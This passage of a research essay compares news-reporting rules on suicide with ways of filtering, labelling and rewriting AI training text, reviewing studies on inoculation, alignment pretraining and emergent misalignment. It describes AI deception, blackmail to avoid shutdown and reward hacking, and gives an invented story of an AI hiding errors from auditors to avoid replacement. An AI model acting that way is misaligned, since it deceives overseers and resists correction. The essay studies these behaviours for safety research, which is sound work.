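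In the flattery example, the model still ends up more flattering than it began. Inoculation limits the damage from harmful examples but doesn't teach the model to do anything better. Removing those examples would also limit the damage, but it would discard anything useful they contain, such as working code.

In several experiments, the unwanted behaviour came back when a user's prompt resembled the training instruction. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When asked for its name in the answer format used in training, the model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten models on the same data with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten made the claim at most 1% of the time when the prompt left out this instruction, but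 nearly every time when it was included.

The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the claim back, at substantial rates that varied widely between models. The differences were smaller on the standard questions, where misaligned answers fell from 11% to 6% with inoculation and rose to 13% when the instruction was restored. A different training instruction, about answering as a well-known twentieth-century person might, suppressed the claim in every model, and only very similar wording brought it back.

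Negation also failed in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which labels unsafe examples with an invented word for "quarantine". Every cue that resembled the label increased misalignment, and negating the label often still brought out the behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. The prompts that restored the behaviour most strongly produced internal activity close to that of the training instruction. An instruction and its negation share most of their words, so they may produce similar activity.

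Inoculation can also affect behaviour that developers want to keep. Tan and colleagues trained a model on Spanish text in capital letters. Inoculating against the Spanish also changed how well the model learned to use capitals, for reasons they could not identify. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes similar failures, including cases where both wanted and unwanted traits came to depend on the instruction. It proposes leaving the instruction off a clean subset of the examples, so that the model is also trained on good behaviour in ordinary contexts.

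Inoculation can still be useful despite these failures. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, found that it substantially reduced emergent misalignment in its own training. Dubiński and colleagues suspected that it might work better there because Anthropic's models learn from their own replies, so they tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When the prompt repeated the exact training instruction, about 12% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned if the model had learned from its own replies, and about 22% if it had learned from another model's. Similar and opposite instructions had no effect on the model trained on its own replies. Training on its own replies also helped a model from DeepSeek but not one from Qwen.

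### Text labelled as false

A label may work differently on facts than on behaviour. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B treat false claims as true. For each claim, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. After this training, the model tended to use such claims in practical tasks and kept to them when a second model argued against them.

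When Slocum and colleagues labelled the documents as false, the label reduced the model's acceptance of egregious claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but not of plausible ones. Apparently the model learned the content of the documents and made little use of the label.

Their standard procedure also included a fixed tag at the start of each document. Combined with the ordinary web pages, the tag made the model much less likely to bring up the false claim in unrelated conversations, but had little effect on how firmly it accepted the claim. Similarly, the children who watched Bandura's films learned more than they showed. This matters most for details of suicide methods, because a warning in front of them may stop a model from bringing them up unprompted but leave them available to anyone who asks.

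Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), however, argue in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* that models can learn which sources to rely on. Slocum and colleagues cite this work as a sign that models favour text that looks trustworthy when their training data conflict.

The two results are compatible if a label works only when the rest of the training text supports it. A model has seen many correct statements about gravity, so treating the labelled documents as false helps it predict those statements. It has seen far less about an obscure technical claim, and nothing else in its training depends on whether that claim is true. A label that reliably marked false text throughout pretraining might work much better than one that appears only during fine-tuning. This explanation is a guess, and testing it would require varying how often the label had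 been accurate earlier in training.

### Labels that developers use afterwards

Labels have worked better when developers also use them after training. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak and colleagues, 2023) tested conditional training, which marks each stretch of pretraining text as acceptable or unacceptable. When the model is in use, the developer puts the "acceptable" mark before each prompt. When the researchers searched for prompts that would provoke toxic replies, the most effective prompt produced an average toxicity score of 0.96 in an ordinary model and 0.16 in one with conditional training. In a similar search for prompts that made models reveal personal information, the model with conditional training did slightly worse than the ordinary one (0.058 against 0.036, on a different scale).

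A label that gives only a text's source can also affect how toxic a model's output is. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes models pretrained on web pages labelled with their source. The researchers sampled 4,096 texts from each model. Starting a text with Wikipedia's address made the output less toxic even in an ordinary model, but the reduction was larger in a model trained on labelled pages.

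Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, used a warning tag in the opposite way, to steer the model away from harmful text. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, inserting the tag at about 5% of positions throughout unsafe pages. As the trained model writes, a search procedure compares several continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag. This method relies on the model learning to detect harmful text, so that text has to stay in the training data.

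Maini and colleagues measured safety by counting how often a model complied with harmful requests from standard test sets. They first fine-tuned each model on school mathematics problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can undo earlier safety training. Models trained with the tag throughout pretraining complied with about 8% of the requests, compared with about 30% for models trained with it only in fine-tuning.

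### Rewriting harmful web pages

In the same study, Maini and colleagues gave web pages a harm score from 0 to 5 and had a smaller language model rewrite those that scored 1 to 3, using 12 styles such as podcasts and classroom lectures. The rewrites were supposed to keep the information, explain why the subject was sensitive, and be safe even if someone read only one sentence. Pages that scored 4 or 5 were turned into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then into educational texts about why such requests are wrong.

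One published example begins with a web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of the country's history, connected to racism. The framing is much better, but as with the edited newspaper item, rewriting also removed facts. The published part of the conversation no longer mentions the town or the year.

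| Pretraining text | Harmful requests the model complied with |
|---|---|
| Original web text, all scores | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages (score 0) | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Adding the rewritten pages to the safest ones reduced compliance by 10.2 percentage points, but it also gave the model a large amount of text on subjects it had hardly seen. Compared with training on the original web text, the reduction was 5.2 points, but the original text also contained the worst pages, which the rewritten set left out. Isolating the effect of framing would require a model trained on the safest pages plus the unaltered originals of the rewritten ones, with the same amount of text on each subject.

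Maini and colleagues write that moral education brought the largest gain, but by their figures it reduced compliance by 5.1 points, while the refusals reduced it by 8.5. The larger effect of the refusals makes sense given the loss formula, because they train the model to predict a refusal after a harmful request, which is exactly what the test measures. The parent's explanation of the postcard trains the model to predict text in a conversation between a parent and a child, and what the model learns there has to carry over to a very different situation. Rewriting can therefore have the same problem as labelling if the good framing appears only in contexts that users never create.

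### Documents about well-behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied what the training text contained about AI systems. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. Some models also received invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision. In one set the AI behaves well, and in the other it deceives people, seeks power or avoids being shut down.

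The researchers then gave each model short scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often it chose the misaligned one. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The added documents covered 2,671 of these scenarios. The researchers included another 1,503 without matching documents to test whether the effect would generalise. The last column of the table shows the results for the covered scenarios after post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Every model went through the same post-training.

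| Pretraining text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without | With matching documents, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% | 13% |

The fall from 45% to 9% combines several changes, because the first model saw none of the added documents. Comparing 51% with 9% is better. Each scenario had about 2,800 documents of each kind, so topic and quantity were nearly the same and can't explain the gap. But the AI does different things in the two sets, so they are like news stories about a recovery and a death, rather than two framings of one death. The experiment therefore supports adding good examples more than it supports reframing bad ones. The good examples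 often mentioned the harmful option and explained why the AI rejected it, so they didn't work by avoiding the subject.

The starting figure of 45% is close to the 50% that random guessing would give. Tice and colleagues presented the two actions in both orders, so a model that always chose the first one would also score exactly 50%. The model trained on ordinary web text had the strongest bias towards one position. Part of the improvement may therefore come from better-informed answers rather than better intentions.

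Tice and colleagues also tried public-domain novels, among them *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI companion. These stories worked much worse than the matched documents added at the same stage, even though the stories came to about 880 million tokens and the documents to roughly 500 million. A favourable picture of AI was evidently not enough. The researchers think the stories may have spent too many words on plot and scenery, or been too far from the high-stakes decisions in the test.

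Timing had a large effect. When the researchers added the documents only in the last 1% of training, before post-training, the misaligned choices fell to 1% with the good examples and rose to 74% with the bad ones. After post-training, these figures were 15% and 46%. Oddly, the model that saw bad examples throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action less often after post-training (27%) than the model that had seen only web text (35%).

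Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. They trained each model only once, however, so the difference could also be due to chance. The benefit of the good examples is better supported because it appeared at every stage they tried. Post-training reduced the advantage over ordinary web text from 36 points to 22. But the good examples did not protect models against emergent misalignment, and they lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points.

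### Why deleting harmful text helped in one study and not in another

Removing discussion of AI from the training data reduced misaligned choices in Tice and colleagues' models from 45% to 31%. But removing unsafe web pages increased compliance with harmful requests in Maini and colleagues' models from 38.8% to 43.8%. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) supports keeping some harmful text. Models pretrained on more toxic text were better at recognising toxicity and represented it more distinctly from other concepts, which should make it easier to suppress. The researchers also found signs that too much toxic text makes toxicity harder to control.

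The two deletion studies removed different things and tested different abilities. To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise it as harmful, and a model trained only on the safest pages has had little chance to learn how. In Tice and colleagues' test, the model had to predict what an AI would do. Stories about scheming machines give it examples of bad behaviour, so removing them leaves less to imitate. If this explanation is right, deletion is a reasonable remedy when the main danger is imitation, but a poor one when the model has to recognise the harm to avoid it.

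## Applying the reporting rules to training text

An editor with a harmful story can drop it, cut parts of it, print it less prominently, rewrite it, or publish a better story beside it. Developers can do much the same with a training corpus, the text a model learns from. The table translates five of the WHO's rules into operations on a corpus.

| Rule for journalists | Operation on the corpus | Kind of operation |
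|---|---|---|
| Leave out the method | Delete the specifics that would help someone do the harm, and keep the rest of the document | Filtering |
| Avoid prominence and repetition | Remove duplicates, and lower the sampling weight (how often training draws on a document) | Filtering |
| Don't present the act as a solution | Rewrite the motive and the outcome, or add a comment on them | Recontextualization |
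| Show alternatives | Add another course of action that was open to the character | Recontextualization |
| Publish recovery stories | Add new documents in which someone in the same situation acts well | Adding data |

Recontextualizing a story can change its events as well as its framing, for example by giving it a new outcome. The rules on prominence also don't carry over exactly, because a corpus has no front page. The closest equivalent is repetition, since a document that appears ten times contributes to the training loss ten times. A document's place in the training order may matter too.

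Tice and colleagues suggest a similar combination for text about AI. They would add examples of AI behaving well, recontextualize existing discussion of misbehaving AI, and delete selectively. They suggest deleting detailed discussion of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when someone is watching. They tested addition and deletion but not recontextualization. Models chose the misaligned action in 9.2% of scenarios when good examples were added, and in 4.2% when most other discussion of AI was also deleted.

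Deletion is already common practice. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a language model, lists removing duplicates, "not safe for work" content and personal data, but no rewriting. There is also good evidence for deleting hazardous specifics. *If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (2025) summarises work in which Anthropic removed text related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which weakened the model's harmful capabilities without lowering its performance on standard tests. It also cites a study by O'Brien and colleagues, which found that such filtering resisted deliberate attempts to undo it by fine-tuning far better than safety methods applied after pretraining.

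### A story about deception, rewritten

Suppose that a corpus contains this invented story:

*Tern, an AI system, kept the stock records for a chain of pharmacies. It learned that the company would replace it unless its error rate fell below 2%. The auditors read only the report for the first Monday of each month, so Tern held back its errors on those days and entered them on the Tuesday. The auditors were satisfied, and Tern kept the records for another five years. Lying was the only way it could have survived.*

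A developer who applied the rules might produce this:

*Tern, an AI system, kept the stock records for a chain of pharmacies. It learned that the company would replace it unless its error rate fell below 2%. Tern made the rate look lower than it was. It could have reported the errors and asked the staff to help find their cause, although the company might still have replaced it. Managers trusted the false figures, and two branches ran out of medicines that patients needed. Tern then told the managers what it had done, because patients depended on the records and nobody could correct errors they didn't know about.*

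The new version leaves out the trick with the Monday reports, adds an alternative and no longer presents lying as the only way to survive. It also changes the events, replacing five successful years with a shortage and a confession. A version that changed only the framing would keep the five successful years and add that Tern had put patients at risk throughout. If the original appeared on fifty websites, the developer would also remove the copies. The equivalent of a recovery story would be a separate document in which Tern reports its errors from the start.

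Rewriting the story makes it less realistic, because some deceptions do succeed for years. It also removes the fact that errors can move from one day to the next, which a model that checks audit reports for manipulation would need to recognise this deception. A developer could keep the original to train a separate monitoring model, but would then have to maintain two corpora.

A model might also learn the wrong thing from the new version. If deception is always discovered in rewritten stories, a model may learn that deception fails rather than that it is wrong, which gives the model no reason to be honest when nobody is likely to check. The rewritten Tern still lies when threatened with replacement, so a model could learn that AI systems usually react this way. If the story ended with the company replacing Tern after the confession, honesty would seem to harm Tern, and if the company kept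 Tern, confessing would look like another way to survive.

Tern's reasons may matter more than the ending. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI passes up a chance to act unethically. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in similar test scenarios fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. The transcripts were demonstrations of an assistant at work, not pretraining documents, but the results suggest that the last sentence of the new story matters more than the confession alone.

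Kutasov and colleagues also tested something close to recovery stories. They trained a model on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, mixed with fiction about well-behaved AI. In a test where an AI can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Tice and colleagues had little success with fiction. Anthropic's stories may have worked better because they describe the character's decisions and inner state, but the models and tests also differed. Kutasov and colleagues say they are uncertain what such stories need to work.

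### Does rewriting do more than deleting?

Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, compared deleting harmful training text with correcting it. Epifano fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice, mixed with an equal number of harmless conversations. Some versions of the data left out a random share of the bad answers, and others replaced the same answers with correct ones. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to a set of general questions, averaged over three training runs.

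| Change to the bad answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5% |
| Delete a quarter | 26.8% |
| Delete a quarter, and add correct answers to other medical questions | 23.1% |
| Correct a quarter | 19.5% |
| Delete half | 26.3% |
| Correct half | 14.1% |

Correcting the answers clearly worked better than deleting them. At the one-quarter level, roughly half of this advantage also appeared when the correct answers were to other questions, so part of the benefit probably comes from adding good data on the subject. But a corrected answer gives different advice, so correction isn't reframing. When Epifano had a tenth of the bad answers reworded with their content intact, the rate was 29.6%, no better than leaving them alone. No version of the data kept the bad advice and criticised it.

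The pretraining study *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that. The researchers left harmful documents in the corpus and inserted short first-person comments, which a language model wrote according to a list of values. A 3-billion-parameter model that saw these comments throughout pretraining chose the risky option in moral dilemmas 18 percentage points less often than one that saw the same documents without comments. Filtering out the harmful documents brought no such improvement.

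Both models saw the harmful text equally often, so exposure can't explain the gap. But the comments did more than reframe harmful text, because Minder and colleagues also added them to an equal amount of harmless text. In a smaller model, the method worked less well when only the harmful documents had comments. The comments are also examples of good reasoning in the voice the assistant later uses, so some of the benefit may come from the added data. The improvement on the dilemmas depended on later training in the same style, and the results come from a single random seed.

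Comments also take less compute to generate than rewrites. The harmful documents in that corpus total 27.6 billion tokens, and rewriting them in full might take about as many new tokens. The comments total 2.7 billion, including those on harmless documents. Maini and colleagues generated over 100 billion tokens of rewritten web text with a fairly small model of 8 billion parameters. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes an even shorter annotation, a label after each segment marking it safe or unsafe. An end-of-text marker follows each unsafe label, so the model learns to stop writing there, although the rest of the document stays in the training text. The model still learns to predict the unsafe segment itself.

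Rewriting also introduces errors. By one automated check, 14 of Epifano's 1,712 corrections (0.8%) still gave bad advice. At that rate, a developer who rewrote ten million documents would leave about 80,000 bad ones. Some rewordings meant to preserve the content made it worse, for instance by changing "often considered harmless" to "completely safe".

Models also fill gaps with whatever such texts usually contain. In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), models rewrote patients' accounts in a clinical style, and 34% of the rewrites stated an age that the patient had not given. The share of rewrites with invented details ranged from 5% to 39% depending on the model. A developer could check the output automatically, but a classifier that scores the quality of the new text could miss invented details in a well-written page. *Recycling the Web* (2025) used this kind of classifier to select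 the best rewrites of web pages.

Rewritten text could also make a model too cautious. Minder and colleagues found that a model Maini and colleagues had trained on rewritten pages and refusals declined 33.2% of harmless requests. When Minder and colleagues applied their own post-training to the pretrained version of that model, it declined 17.3%, close to the rate for their own models. Most of the excess therefore seems to come from the original post-training rather than the rewritten pages.

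### Where the comparison with readers fails

News of a suicide affects a small, vulnerable minority of readers, probably because they identify with the person who died, become distressed, and for a while can easily call the method to mind. Any resulting rise in suicides usually ends within weeks or months. A model, by contrast, trains on every document in its corpus, and what it learns does not fade with time. It then uses the same parameters to answer every user.

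The advice to leave out method detail still applies despite this difference, and it becomes more important. A model can repeat a method that a reader might forget, and it can do so for anyone who asks, including people in crisis. The advice against repetition also still applies, but because repeated documents have more weight in the loss, rather than because repeated reports may make suicide seem normal to a reader. Spreading the documents out over time would not help in the way that a pause in news coverage might.

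The advice to publish recovery stories also applies to training text. These stories give a model good behaviour to predict in situations where it would otherwise draw on stories of bad behaviour, an effect that doesn't depend on hope. Their benefit to people seems limited to vulnerable readers, but a model has no such subgroup. The closest equivalent is a rare kind of prompt that brings out behaviour the usual tests miss.

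Identification has a partial equivalent in AI training. In one of Kutasov and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Minder and colleagues found that first-person comments improved a small model's choices on questions about the listed values, while third-person comments had little effect. Who speaks or acts in a document therefore seems to affect what a model learns from it. But a link between a name and a way of behaving is much simpler than admiration for a singer, and nobody has shown that a model copies famous characters more than obscure ones.

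Rules that protect readers from distress don't apply to training text, because nothing in the training loss corresponds to distress. Listing a crisis line in a training document can't help the model either, although it may teach the model to give such information to users. It is least clear whether the rule against presenting an act as a solution applies. For readers, the rule depends on the theory that people learn from the consequences they see others experience, but a model in pretraining gains nothing by imitating a liar who succeeds.

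Later training can weaken the effects of earlier training. When Minder and colleagues trained their finished models further on 60,000 chemistry education examples, compliance with one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples kept compliance at about 2%. The improvements from Anthropic's documents, however, lasted through its reinforcement learning, a later stage that trains a model using scores for its attempts at tasks. A developer who changes a corpus therefore has to test the model again after every later stage of training.

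### An experiment on detail, framing and dose

To find out whether framing matters by itself, researchers could vary three things in every combination, which is called a factorial design:

- **Detail:** the documents explain how the deception worked, or leave this out.
- **Framing:** they endorse the deception, report it neutrally or criticise it.
- **Dose:** they make up 0.1% or 1% of the training text.

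This gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 conditions. Each invented event would appear in six versions with the same length, topic and outcome. A description of the office could fill the space left by a deleted trick. Criticism would have to come before the deception as well as after it. The tricks should exploit fictional software, so that the model could learn them only from these documents and nobody else could use them. A control condition would use harmless documents about the same offices.

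The researchers would measure knowledge and disposition separately. To test knowledge, they would ask the model to explain how a trick works and to spot it in a set of records. To test disposition, they would count how often the model deceived someone in new situations where it could. Only some of these prompts should resemble the training documents, since a criticised behaviour may return when a prompt contains a familiar cue.

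If the comparison with news reports is sound, removing detail should mainly reduce how much a model can say about the trick, critical framing should mainly reduce how often it deceives, and training on more of this text should strengthen both effects. A model trained on detailed, critical documents should be able to describe the trick but seldom use it.

Suppose that critical framing reduces deceptive answers from 20% to 15%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

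n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.20 − 0.15)² ≈ 900

independent answers. Repeated answers to one question are not independent. Epifano collected 1,120 answers from each model, but these were 20 answers to each of 56 questions. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.2, the 20 are worth only about four, and the 1,120 about 230. It is better to ask 900 different questions once each.

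Even independent answers from one trained model describe only that model. A second run on the same documents may behave differently because it starts from different random numbers and reads the documents in a different order. Epifano's three pairs of runs gave an average difference of 7.3 points between correcting and deleting a quarter of the bad answers, with an interval from 1.5 to 13.2. With that much variation, three pairs would detect a true 5-point difference only about half the time, while five pairs would detect it more than nine times in ten. Collecting more answers from the same models can't replace more runs. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) report variation over five random seeds, but these appear to be seeds for generating answers, which can't show how much a second training run would differ.

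The factorial design helps because every run contributes to all three comparisons. Two runs per condition make 24 in total and give eight matched pairs of endorsing and critical framing. According to Tice and colleagues, one full training run for a model with 6.9 billion parameters takes about 20,000 hours on an H100, a chip widely used for training, so 24 runs would take about 480,000 hours. If the researchers started from a shared model and added the documents only in the last 50 billion of 550 billion tokens, the total would be roughly 44,000 hours.

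But adding the documents only late in pretraining could miss a real effect. When Minder and colleagues added their comments only late in pretraining, the model's choices in moral dilemmas did not improve. Sam and colleagues found that the best time to introduce rewritten text depended on how they generated the model's answers. If late documents had no effect, the researchers would need to repeat at least the endorsing and critical conditions from the start of pretraining.

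The comparison with news reports would be weakened most clearly if models trained on documents that endorse deception and models trained on documents that criticize it were equally deceptive, with intervals narrow enough to rule out a useful difference. Developers would then have little reason to reframe harmful text and could delete it or add better examples. The comparison would also be weaker if framing changed a model's factual recall as much as its behavior, or if criticism reduced deception only on prompts that resemble the training documents. If more critical text made models more deceptive, the WHO's caution about volume would apply to models too. That would support the comparison, but recontextualizing large amounts of harmful text would be a mistake.

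One result already casts doubt on the broader hope that good documents protect a model. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on synthetic documents did not prevent emergent misalignment from reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Documents may change what a model does in situations like those they describe, but still fail to protect it when later training directly rewards bad behaviour.
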